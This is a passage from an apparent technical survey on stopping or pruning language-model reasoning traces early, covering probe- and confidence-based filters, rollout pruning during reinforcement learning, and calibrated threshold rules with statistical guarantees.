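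The evidence for rejecting steps early is that a PRM's score for a partial step correlates with its score for the finished step, at above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. But a PRM that gives a high score to a plausible wrong step will usually give a high score to the first half of that step too, so the correlation can be high even if neither score predicts whether the final answer is correct.

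The steps may also have been short. In the simplified model, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L). A correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a step length of about 53 tokens, and 0.9 at 64 tokens implies about 79, so a 32-token prefix would already contain 40–60% of the step. We can't apply the results to the first 32 tokens of a 30,000-token trace.

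### STEP: a probe and a full memory

*Hidden States as Early Signals* describes STEP, a pruning system built for traces of that length. STEP's scorer is a two-layer probe that takes as input the policy's last hidden state at the blank line ending each step. A trace's score is the mean of its step scores so far. Liang and colleagues trained one probe per policy on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces from older competition problems.

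Like Speculative Rejection, STEP uses GPU memory to decide when to reject traces, but it drops only the lowest-scoring trace each time memory fills. This is meant to keep traces from waiting for memory. When the KV cache is full, an ordinary inference system suspends some traces, discards or moves their stored results, and rebuilds them once another trace has finished. In one measurement with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this waiting took about 40% of the total time.

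Liang and colleagues mainly compare STEP with majority voting over 64 traces, using three policies and five groups of tests in mathematics, science, code and logic. They report that STEP cut the time per problem by 45–70% on average, with individual reductions ranging from 8% to 74%. The reductions were largest on competition mathematics, where traces are long. On the three tests with shorter traces, STEP cut the Qwen model's time by only 8–12%, presumably because memory seldom filled.

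STEP was more accurate than majority voting in all 15 combinations, by 0.3 to 6.3 points. Pruning doesn't explain this gain. STEP ends with a vote weighted by the probe's scores, and Liang and colleagues also tried that vote on all 64 complete traces.

| Policy and test | Majority vote | Weighted vote, nothing dropped | STEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
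| Qwen-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-4B, GPQA | 68.1% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 67.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% |

Dropping traces lowered results by zero to 2.5 points compared with the same vote over all traces. That loss is modest given that it halved the time on long problems, and the weighting more than made up for it.

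### DeepConf, a filter without a learned score

A probe has to beat signals that need no training. The best-known of these is the policy's own confidence in its next token, which DeepConf, a 2025 method, uses to stop traces. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune as You Generate*, give the confidence at token t as

H_t = −Σ_j log P_t(j),

where P_t(j) is the probability of each token j in the vocabulary. When the policy is sure of one token, the others have tiny probabilities, and the sum is large. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 13.8, while four equal probabilities give 5.5. DeepConf averages these numbers over a sliding window and can score a trace by its lowest window, so one uncertain passage is enough to condemn it.

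The version that Liang and colleagues tested first runs 16 traces to the end and sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% would pass. It then starts the other 48 traces and stops each one as soon as its confidence falls below the threshold.

DeepConf generated fewer tokens than STEP in 13 of the 15 combinations but took longer in all 15. A breakdown for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 helps explain why.

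| Method, 64 traces | Waiting | Generating | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1,526 s | 1,256 s | 2,782 s |
| DeepConf | 263 s | 1,406 s | 1,669 s |
| STEP | 0 s | 1,024 s | 1,024 s |

DeepConf spent more time generating than majority voting did, although it wrote roughly half as many tokens on this kind of problem. Ranking the two methods by tokens saved would therefore put the slower one first. DeepConf's two stages run one after the other, and each lasts at least as long as its slowest trace. Waiting for memory accounts for less than half of the time gap between DeepConf and STEP, and most of the rest probably comes from the warm-up stage.

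STEP was also more accurate than DeepConf in 13 of the 15 combinations. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that confidence is a weak signal because it tends to be low where the policy stops to reconsider and high in passages full of formulas, even when the formulas are wrong. A rule based on the least confident window may therefore stop a trace just as the policy begins to correct a mistake.

### Pruning during reinforcement learning

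The same loop can save computation when the traces are used for training. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the policy generates a group of traces for each problem, an answer checker rewards the correct ones, and an update makes the policy more likely to generate similar traces. Generating the traces took at least half of the training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026).

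The aim is different here, because the policy also learns from failures. GRPO, a widely used method, gives each trace an advantage of

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where r is the trace's reward, 1 or 0. If every trace in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Suppose 12 of 16 traces are correct. A perfect filter that kept the best eight would leave eight correct traces and no learning signal. Keeping four correct and four wrong ones would give the strongest signal that eight traces can provide.

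Xu and colleagues built ARRoL, a filter that aims to keep a balance of successful and failed traces. A small network, trained on the rewards as the policy trains, scores each trace after 512 tokens using the policy's hidden states. ARRoL converts the score into a probability of success, then randomly drops about half of the traces, with odds that move the remaining ones towards an even split. Training ran 1.6 to 1.7 times faster.

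Rejecting partial traces during generation cut the average training step for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy from 188 to 113 seconds. Of the 75 seconds saved, 34 came from generation and 41 from processing fewer traces afterwards. A filter on complete traces could also have saved those 41 seconds.

Xu and colleagues also report that average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points across six tests. For GRPO, much of this gain comes from three competition tests on which a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. On the other three tests, which measure ordinary accuracy, the average gain was 0.2 points or less for the two larger Qwen policies, 1.0 for the smallest Qwen policy and 2.6 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The safest interpretation is that pruning saved time without harming the policy.

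Using the learned score to choose which traces to drop, rather than dropping half of them blindly, raised accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.7 to 2.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.1 to 6.9 points for Llama. The average share of correct traces in a Qwen group rose from 32% to 40%. This suggests that the network could tell apart some traces of the same problem after 512 tokens, which the probe that Bulut rebuilt could not do. However, a policy that had learned more would also produce more correct traces.

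### What reward a stopped trace receives

ARRoL leaves stopped traces out of the update. Other methods give them a reward, and then a wrong prediction becomes a wrong lesson.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as database queries. Its predictor, Precog-RM, turns each action and its result into a vector and compares the unfinished sequence with earlier successes and failures on the same task. When the estimated probability of success is high or low enough, the system stops the trace and uses the predicted outcome as its reward. On held-out customer-service tasks, a confidence threshold of 0.9 stopped 45% of traces early, and 84% of those predictions were right. A threshold of 0.8 roughly doubled the savings from stopping early, but only 74% of the predictions were right. On medical tasks,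 the predictions were close to chance.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the retail part of the customer-service benchmark. Each row is an average of three runs.

| Computing saved | Success rate after training | Share of the normal gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 35.0% | 100% |
| 10.1% | 35.6% | 104% |
| 47.3% | 31.9% | 78% |
| 63.0% | 28.3% | 53% |

Gill and colleagues call the setup that saved 47.3% comparable to the baseline because the difference in score is within one standard deviation. With only three runs, that is a weak test, and the best estimate is that the setup lost a fifth of the gain over the untrained model, which scored 20.8%. It also relied on successes and failures collected in advance from a larger model.

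The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) proposes a stricter standard, which is to compare how much computing methods need to reach the same quality. By that standard, Precog-RM's larger savings count only if ordinary training would have needed more computing to reach 31.9%. A comparison at an equal number of training steps can't show whether it would have.

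At each token, *ESPO* (2026) measures how much less likely the chosen token was than the policy's most likely token, smooths this gap over time, and compares the result with a value model's estimate. If the accumulated deviation is too large relative to that estimate, the trace ends and receives the reward for failure. *ESPO* acknowledges that this can end "locally uncertain but globally recoverable trajectories". Rewarding these traces as failures teaches the policy to avoid prefixes from which it might have recovered. To limit the damage, the method applies the rule only after the value model has had some training.

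A score can be useful for training even if it predicts the outcome poorly. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped every trace of a coding agent after 40 turns and had a language model grade the unfinished work against task-specific criteria. They used no value model, but a stronger model had written the criteria by comparing earlier traces with their test results. When two traces of the same task had different final results, the grades ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time. Even so, the agent trained with these grades resolved 51.6% of test issues, compared with 49.7% for training with complete traces and real test results. Training also used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the preparation of the criteria.

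Yao and colleagues point out that grades can differ between traces with the same final result. Ordinary training discarded 34.3% of its groups because all the traces passed or all failed, while the grader left only 9.9% unranked. The 1.9-point margin is uncertain because the error estimates leave out variation between training runs, and each run used only 250 training tasks.

Some systems stop traces early without predicting whether they will succeed. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops an agent's traces when the attempts at one task have become too similar to teach the policy much. Its training test replayed a fixed set of 100 groups for 20 steps, so it can't show how pruning would affect a policy that generates new data as it trains. *TAILROLL* (2026) stops the slowest traces once enough others in the group have finished, and still uses their partial text. Since wrong traces tend to be longer,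 this rule probably stops more wrong traces than correct ones, even though it doesn't score them.

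## Setting the rejection threshold

Four rules for setting a filter's threshold are common. A quota stops a fixed share of the traces. An error-balancing rule uses the threshold that produced the fewest or least serious mistakes on held-out data. A utility rule stops a trace when stopping has a higher value than continuing. A guaranteed limit caps the share of correct traces that the filter may stop.

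### Four rules on the same scores

Suppose the policy with 40% accuracy writes 1,000 traces, and a perfectly calibrated value model scores each one once, partway through.

| Score | Traces | Would finish correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 250 | 10 |
| 0.16 | 250 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 170 |

The four rules can cut these traces in four different places.

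| Rule | Setting | Traces stopped | Correct traces lost | Accuracy of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quota | Stop the lowest half | 500 | 50 (12.5%) | 70% |
| Error balance | Both mistakes cost the same | 600 | 90 (22.5%) | 77.5% |
| Utility | Giving up is worth 0.75 | 800 | 230 (57.5%) | 85% |
| Guaranteed limit | Lose at most 10% of correct traces | 250 | 10 (2.5%) | 52% |

A quota suits a fixed compute budget. The cuts that Speculative Rejection makes when GPU memory fills up are quotas too.

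For the error-balancing rule, let a be the penalty for rejecting a correct trace and b the penalty for keeping a wrong one. A trace with value v is correct with probability v, so the expected penalty is av for rejecting it and b(1 − v) for keeping it. The best threshold is therefore b/(a + b). With equal penalties, the threshold is 0.5, which gives 90 false rejections and 90 false acceptances here. This total of 180 errors is the lowest any threshold can achieve.

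If the scores aren't calibrated, the developer can try every threshold on held-out traces and keep the best. On a small sample, though, the best threshold does well partly by luck. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, tuned stopping thresholds for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 AIME problems at a time. Thresholds that met an error target on those 50 often exceeded it on the remaining problems. Adding a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows kept the error below the target.

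The utility row assumes that a stopped problem goes to a stronger model, for a reward of 0.75 after the extra cost. Stopping loses 57.5% of the correct traces, but the stronger model will solve most of those problems. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.77, compared with 0.40 for never stopping and 0.75 for sending everything to the stronger model.

The guaranteed limit is the most cautious of the four in this example. Stopping the second group too would raise the loss to 12.5%, so the filter must let those 250 traces run, although 210 of them will fail.

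### When ranking is enough

A developer can set the threshold by quota, so that the filter stops a fixed share of traces. To stop 30% of traces with a rule that checks the score at every token, the developer records the lowest score that each held-out trace reaches and sets the threshold at the 30th percentile of those minimums. When Davidov and colleagues set thresholds this way on half of a test set, the share stopped in the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Squaring every score, or taking its square root, left their results exactly the same, because a quota depends only on the order of the scores.

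Noise in the scores is more harmful than a distorted scale because it changes the order of the traces. When Davidov and colleagues added random noise as large as the spread of the traces' lowest scores, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1–2%. Noise twice as large reduced it by 7–9%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was more sensitive to noise.

The utility rule needs calibrated scores because it compares them with an amount defined outside the model. If a value model gives 0.80 to traces that succeed 60% of the time, a filter with a threshold of 0.75 will keep traces it should reject. Calibration is harder when each trace is scored repeatedly. When a noisy score first drops below the threshold, noise has often pushed it down, so the true value at that moment tends to be higher than the score. Davidov and colleagues therefore recalibrate using only the scores at the moment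 of stopping. They convert those scores into observed success rates with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

Calibration alone does not limit false rejections. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a calibrated score is 0.005 for 99% of traces and 0.5 for the remaining 1%. A developer who wants to lose at most 1% of correct traces might reject everything that scores 0.01 or less. Out of 100,000 traces, that rejects 99,000, of which 495 are correct, and keeps 1,000, of which 500 are correct. Each rejected trace had only a 0.5% chance of being correct, but the filter rejected so many that it lost almost half of the correct traces.

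### What the stopped traces would have done

When the score is calibrated, two lines of arithmetic give the cost of any threshold. Let p be the accuracy without a filter, q the share of traces that the filter stops, and v their average value when they stop. Then

accuracy of the rest = (p − qv) / (1 − q)

share of correct traces lost = qv / p.

In the quota row of the table, p is 0.4, q is 0.5 and v is 0.1. Accuracy rises from 40% to 0.35/0.5 = 70%, and the filter loses 0.05/0.4 = 12.5% of the correct traces. The system delivers 350 correct answers instead of 400, and 150 wrong ones instead of 600. If the average value v were 0.2, accuracy would rise only to 60% and the loss would double to 25%.

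When a policy rarely fails, a filter that rejects a fixed share of its traces soon starts to discard correct ones. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for agents that operate a computer. After the riskiest 20% of runs were rejected, 88.2% of the remaining runs fully solved their tasks, and the rejected runs contained 52% of all failures. These figures imply that about 80% of all runs succeeded, as did about half of the rejected ones. The rejected runs failed at more than twice the average rate, but rejecting them still discarded about 12% of the successes.

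### Stopping when giving up is worth more

Davidov and colleagues studied the utility rule in the most detail. In their setup, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. Stopping might mean asking a person, calling a stronger model or simply declining to answer. The rule is to stop at the first token where

V(prefix) < r.

If S is the accuracy of the traces that finish, the average reward is qr + (1 − q)S. Raising r makes the filter stop more traces and stop them sooner.

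If the values are exact, this rule beats never stopping. Stopping a trace gives a reward of r, and the rule does so only when finishing the trace would give a lower average reward, V. The two policies treat all other traces identically. The gain is therefore the average of r − V over the stopped traces, multiplied by the share of traces stopped. With r = 0.3 and half the traces stopped at an average value of 0.1, the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

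Davidov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gain. If no single token changes the value by more than L, a trace that starts above the threshold can be at most L below it when the rule stops it. With L = 0.02, each such stop adds at most 0.02 to the reward. For a trace whose value falls slowly, the main benefit of stopping is the tokens saved, and the reward doesn't count those unless the developer includes them in r.

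### Why a later check can do better

V is calculated as if the policy always runs to the end, so it doesn't account for the option to continue for a while and stop later if things go badly. That option can be worth a lot when it will soon be clear whether a trace's approach works.

Suppose r is 0.30 and a prefix has a value of 0.25. Over the next 500 tokens, the policy has a 0.25 probability of finding the key step, which would raise the value to 0.85. If it misses the step, the value falls to 0.05. The expected value after those 500 tokens is therefore still 0.25.

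| Decision | Expected reward |
| --- | --- |
| Never stop | 0.25 |
| Stop now, as the rule requires | 0.30 |
| Check once, 500 tokens later | 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.44 |

The rule beats never stopping but loses to the later check. Davidov and colleagues put a limit on this loss. Compared with a policy that checks only at position k, the rule's reward is lower by at most

E[ 1{stopped before k} × max(V_k − r, 0) ],

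where V_k is the value that the trace would have had at position k if it had continued. In the example, this recovery term is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14, which is exactly the difference between 0.30 and 0.44. The term is zero if a trace never climbs back above the threshold by position k once it has fallen below it. It is also zero when the competing check comes before the first token, because the rule can't have stopped anything earlier.

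The rule is therefore safest with policies that rarely recover, and reasoning models recover often. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for a policy that already earns the highest possible reward. But such a policy always reaches a correct answer if one exists, so the value of its traces never changes midway and monitoring them gains nothing. For ordinary policies, a developer can reduce the loss by setting the threshold somewhat below r or by waiting for several low scores in a row before rejecting a trace.

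### Results on GSM8K and OlympiadBench

The experiments used two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and a probe that scored every token. The competing methods decided only once whether to stop a trace, either before the first token or at a fixed position (token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench). They included a similar probe, a prompt asking the model whether it could answer correctly, and a version of the model fine-tuned to abstain. The table gives selective accuracy on OlympiadBench when each method stopped 90% of traces.

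| Policy | No stopping | Best method before the first token | Best method at token 100 | Value rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These are large gains, and the value rule led at every stopping rate Davidov and colleagues tested. A probe trained on one dataset also beat the competing methods on the other. But the figures at 90% are based on few problems, because the test split was a fifth of the data and a tenth of that is only 2% of the dataset. The five repeated runs retrained the probe without drawing new problems.

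Filtering this strictly discards most of the correct answers. Phi-3 solves 16% of the problems without filtering. The filter keeps a tenth of its traces, of which 64% are correct, so it leaves correct answers to 6.4% of the problems, a loss of 60%. The filter lost 79% of Qwen2.5's correct answers, but even a perfect filter would have lost 77%, because 43% of the traces were correct and it could keep only 10%.

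On GSM8K, the two models were correct 87% and 88% of the time without filtering. Stopping 10% of traces raised accuracy among the remaining traces to 92%, which implies roughly half of the stopped traces would have been correct. Stopping 90% raised it to 99%.

Part of these gains comes from answering easier problems. A method that decides before the first token uses only the problem, yet it raised Phi-3's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 16% to 34% and Qwen2.5's from 43% to 69%. The rest could come from judging the traces themselves or from estimating difficulty better. A within-problem test would separate the two, but selective accuracy can't because it pools all problems. The timing of the stops on GSM8K suggests that difficulty is the source. With 60–80% of traces stopped, the median stop came after only 9–14 tokens, when the reasoning had hardly begun. At that depth, the early probe that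 Bulut tested was no better than chance when comparing traces of the same problem.

A threshold shared across problems can stop every trace of a hard problem. That is not a drawback when the filter only decides which problems to hand over. To choose among several traces of one problem, a developer can avoid this by applying a quota to each problem's traces separately.

The rule saved less compute than deciding at the start, because a stopped trace has already used some tokens. At a 10% stopping rate, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe that used only the prompt, and at a 90% rate it saved 92–95% as many.

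### Checking more than once

The risk of rejecting a good trace grows quickly with the number of looks. If each look falsely rejects 5% of good traces and the looks are independent, ten looks would reject about 40% of them (1 − 0.95^10).

In practice, scores from repeated checks are correlated, which lowers the loss. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the loss is about 25%. It falls to about 12% with a correlation of 0.9, and to 5% if all ten scores are identical.

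The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of looks. Allowing 0.5% per look keeps the total for ten looks within 5%, however correlated the scores are. For a score that updates after each of 10,000 tokens, the allowance per look would be 0.0005%, and the filter would almost never stop a trace. A better approach treats the whole sequence of scores as one test.

### E-valuator

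Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator for this purpose. It works on top of any existing score, including the written verdicts of a language-model judge, and limits the share of successful traces that it ever stops, however many looks it takes. It tracks how much better failure explains the scores so far than success does:

M_t = p(scores up to step t, if the trace will fail) / p(scores up to step t, if it will succeed).

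This likelihood ratio, M, starts at 1. Suppose a scorer rates each step "high" or "low", and each step independently has a 20% chance of a low score in a successful trace and a 60% chance in a failing one. Each low score then multiplies M by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The sequence low, low, high, low takes M from 1 to 3, 9, 4.5 and then 13.5.

To lose at most a share α of successful traces, the filter stops a trace when M reaches 1/α. With α = 10%, the limit is 10, and the trace above stops at its fourth step. This works because M stays level on average when the trace is going to succeed (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). If more than a tenth of successful traces could reach 10, freezing M at that point would give an average above 1, which is impossible. Ville's inequality (1939) proves this bound however many times the filter checks M. Among all processes that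 stay level on average on successful traces, the likelihood ratio has the fastest average growth in its logarithm on failing traces.

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. At each step, a logistic regression predicts the chance of success g from all the scores so far. With π as the overall share of successful traces,

M_t = ((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π)).

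The threshold for g depends heavily on the policy's base success rate. A 10% limit stops a trace when g falls to about 0.06 if the policy succeeds 40% of the time, and when g falls to 0.47 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A fixed probability threshold therefore can't hold the same limit for both policies.

Errors in the estimated ratio would undermine the guarantee for the 1/α threshold, so E-valuator sets the threshold from data instead. The developer takes held-out successful traces, records the highest M each one reached, and sorts these maximums. The filter rejects a new successful trace exactly when the trace's maximum exceeds the threshold, so one number per trace accounts for repeated checks. The threshold is one of the sorted maximums, high enough that the filter rejects at most a fraction α of successful traces, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration traces.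 *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this guarantee is weaker than the exact one, since an unlucky calibration sample can break it, but that the filter can be much less conservative in practice.

The calibration set needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful traces. For a 10% limit on rejecting successful traces (α = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, so 29. With only 29, the cut-off must be the highest of the traces' maximum scores. With 100 successful traces, four can score above the cut-off, and with 1,000 about 84 can, so a larger calibration set lets the filter reject closer to 10% of successful traces. A policy with 40% accuracy needs about 73 complete traces to produce 29 successes, and one with 5% accuracy needs about 580. Learning the ratio requires a separate set of labelled traces.

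### What E-valuator caught

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets in mathematics and question answering, using a fifth of the data for calibration. The scorer was either a PRM or Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the chance of success after each action. The scorers were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The table shows results at a 40% limit for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

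| Method | Successful traces stopped | Failing traces stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the 1/α limit | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Calibrated cut-off on the raw score | 12% | 36% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit on every dataset. Both use the same calibrated cut-off, so E-valuator's advantage comes from the likelihood ratio, which uses all the scores so far.

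The token savings were less impressive. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, while the simpler methods used over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But skipping a random 16% of the problems would use about 84% of the tokens and keep about 84% of the correct answers. With scorers this weak, the guarantee limits how many correct answers are lost but doesn't make the filter accurate. Many rejections on MATH came right after the first step, which again suggests that the score partly reflects how hard the problem is.

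A developer can instead limit the share of problems on which the system submits a wrong answer, as Chen and Li (2026) do in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*. They score each written answer by how improbable its least likely tenth of tokens were, rather than with a learned score. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, with a target of 6.5% and a budget of about 4,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%. The limit doesn't restrict how many correct answers the system rejects, and correct answers also fell, from about 29% to 17%.

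### What breaks the guarantee

The limit on false alarms holds for new traces that come from the same distribution as the calibration traces. In *CURA*'s repeated tests under this condition, the false alarm rate exceeded limits of 5%, 10% and 20% in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of tests, respectively, close to the 5% that the method allows.

A new policy, a different sampling temperature, an updated scorer or a harder set of problems can break the assumption. Calibrating on many traces from a few problems can also break it, because traces from the same problem aren't independent. A hundred successful traces from five problems provide much weaker evidence about a new problem than a hundred successful traces from a hundred problems.

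Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, tested how well rules for stopping reasoning early transfer to new tasks. Each rule returns the current answer when it stops, with a guarantee that the loss, the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, is at most 5%. On the task used for calibration, the average loss never exceeded 3.6%. When they applied the rules unchanged to other tasks, the loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. A learned rule calibrated on GSM8K had a loss of 21.6% on MATH-500. Most violations came from moving to tasks with longer traces, where the rules stopped too soon. Moving to tasks with shorter traces mostly made them too cautious. The learned rule failed in as many pairs as a fixed token budget did, even though it adapts to each trace.

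Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs. This requires at least 59 labelled questions, by the same formula as for E-valuator. Some shifts do less damage. When Wang, Suresh and colleagues calibrated thresholds on AIME and tested them on GPQA, and vice versa, the thresholds with a safety margin stayed within their limits.

A shift can go unnoticed because stopped traces have no outcome to check. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits in which the model finishes its reasoning on a sample of problems with known answers.

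Even without a shift, the limit applies only to the average over all problems. In the earlier example with five easy and five hard problems, a filter that rejects every trace for the hard ones loses only 5 of the 50 correct traces, so it meets a 10% limit even though it makes the hard problems impossible to solve.

### Hopeless traces and finished ones

The four threshold rules reject traces that will probably fail, whereas early-exit rules stop traces whose answer is ready. In an example of the latter from Dong and colleagues, two ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question asks for the older person's age in ten years. They interrupted a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at several points and made it answer at once. It gave 99 at the start, 112 after 256 tokens and 109, the correct answer, after 512. The trace continued to 1,060 tokens, and the answer was still 109.

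After 256 tokens, the trace's current answer was wrong, but the trace was going to reach a correct one. A filter that judged the prefix by its current answer would have rejected it, while one that used an accurate value model would have kept it. Distinguishing the current answer's correctness from the final answer's requires two numbers, shown here with invented values.

| Prefix | Correct if the model answers now | Correct if it finishes | Best action |
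| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer ready | 0.95 | 0.95 | Stop and return the answer |
| Promising | 0.10 | 0.80 | Continue |
| Hopeless | 0.04 | 0.05 | Stop and give up |

Wang, Suresh and colleagues use two thresholds: a trace ends with an answer when its confidence rises above the upper one, and the system gives up when confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, so a trace has to keep making progress to continue. On a mixture in which three quarters of the problems were too hard for the model, the upper threshold alone saved little computation because many traces never became confident and ran to the length limit. The lower threshold stopped most of those traces early.

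*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) addresses the case where the answer is ready. A small network trained by reinforcement learning decides after every paragraph whether to stop. Its reward is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for each token. The best time to stop is when answering now is worth at least as much as continuing, after subtracting the penalty for the extra tokens.

A fixed threshold on the current answer's chance of being correct can do much worse than the best stopping rule. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, each further token subtracts 0.0001, and two equally common prefixes both have a 5% chance of being correct now. The first needs 1,000 more tokens to reach the right answer, so continuing it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The second would run for 10,000 more tokens and fail, which scores −1. A threshold treats them alike, so it averages 0.05 if it stops both and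 −0.05 if it continues both. Continuing the first and stopping the second averages 0.475, which is 9.5 times the threshold's best score. Ehab and colleagues prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large for classifiers of the current answer. An exact value model would distinguish these two prefixes, because it would give them values of 1 and 0, but it would still ignore the token penalty.

The experiments compared OS-Pruner with a classifier of the same design that stops when the current answer is probably correct. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with each method at the setting that scored best on a combined measure of accuracy and length.

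| Test | Full reasoning | Classifier | OS-Pruner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 87.5%, 724 tokens | 88.0%, 496 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 77.4%, 3,377 tokens | 76.9%, 2,247 tokens | 78.1%, 1,325 tokens |
| AIME | 48.0%, 9,873 tokens | 47.9%, 9,846 tokens | 47.1%, 9,190 tokens |

The savings almost disappear on the hardest problems, where the model seldom reaches an answer early. The advantage was also smaller with a stronger model. GPT-OSS-20B used 35% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with OS-Pruner, but its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.4%. The classifier's thresholds ranged only from 0.7 to 0.9, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap.

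A simpler alternative is to cut off every trace at the same length. Dong and colleagues compared this fixed budget with a learned stopping rule on 15 combinations of model and task, calibrating both to the same 5% limit on lost questions. On average, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The learned rule was clearly better on mathematics with Qwen models, by 10 to 17 points, but worse on average on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

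## Choosing between complete and partial filtering

Filtering complete answers requires generating many traces that were bound to fail, while filtering prefixes means using less reliable scores. A toy problem small enough to work out by hand shows how large each drawback can be.

### Rejecting sequences or rejecting steps

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) imagine a policy that writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position. A sequence is good if it contains no c.

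With 20 letters, a random sequence is good with probability (2/3)^20, or 0.03%. A filter on complete sequences therefore needs about 3,300 attempts, or 66,500 letters, for each good one. Abandoning every attempt at its first c cuts this to about 10,000 letters, but each new attempt still starts from nothing. If the filter instead redraws only the c and keeps the letters before it, each position takes 1.5 draws on average, or 30 in all. Most of the proportional reduction comes from keeping the good prefix.

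For problems where the bad steps are less obvious, the general rule is to choose the next step with probability proportional to

π(step | prefix) × V(prefix + step),

where π is the policy's own probability. In the toy problem, V is (2/3)^(letters left) for a prefix without a c and zero for any other, so a and b each get 50%. If V is exact, this step-level sampler produces good sequences in exactly the proportions in which the policy would write them. Its cost grows in line with the length, whereas the cost of rejecting whole sequences grows exponentially.

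### How small errors build up

Now suppose the value function overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%. No score is off by more than that, however long the sequence, but the sampler now picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at every position. The last column gives the total variation distance from the correct distribution, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

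| Length | Average number of a's, exact score | Average number of a's, 10% error | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it levels off.

All these sequences are still good, but they are less varied. This matters if the traces go into a vote or a training set, though not if the filter only has to return one correct answer. If the score overrated a kind of step that tends to fail later, the same build-up would also reduce accuracy.

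Their other example has a score that lags one step behind. Each letter is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and a correct sampler would write 1 about 73% of the time. If the score for a prefix ignores its last letter, both choices for the next letter get the same score, so the sampler writes 1 only half the time, as it would with no score. The score reflects each letter one step late, when a sampler that only moves forward can no longer change that letter. A reward model that gives a wrong step a low score only after a contradiction appears would cause the same problem.

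### VGB, a random walk that can erase

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose is VGB, which can delete its last step. At each move it stays put with probability 1/2, a technical device that makes the mathematics work. Otherwise it picks one of the possible moves at random, with these weights:

erase the last step: V(prefix)

add a step: π(step | prefix) × V(prefix + step)

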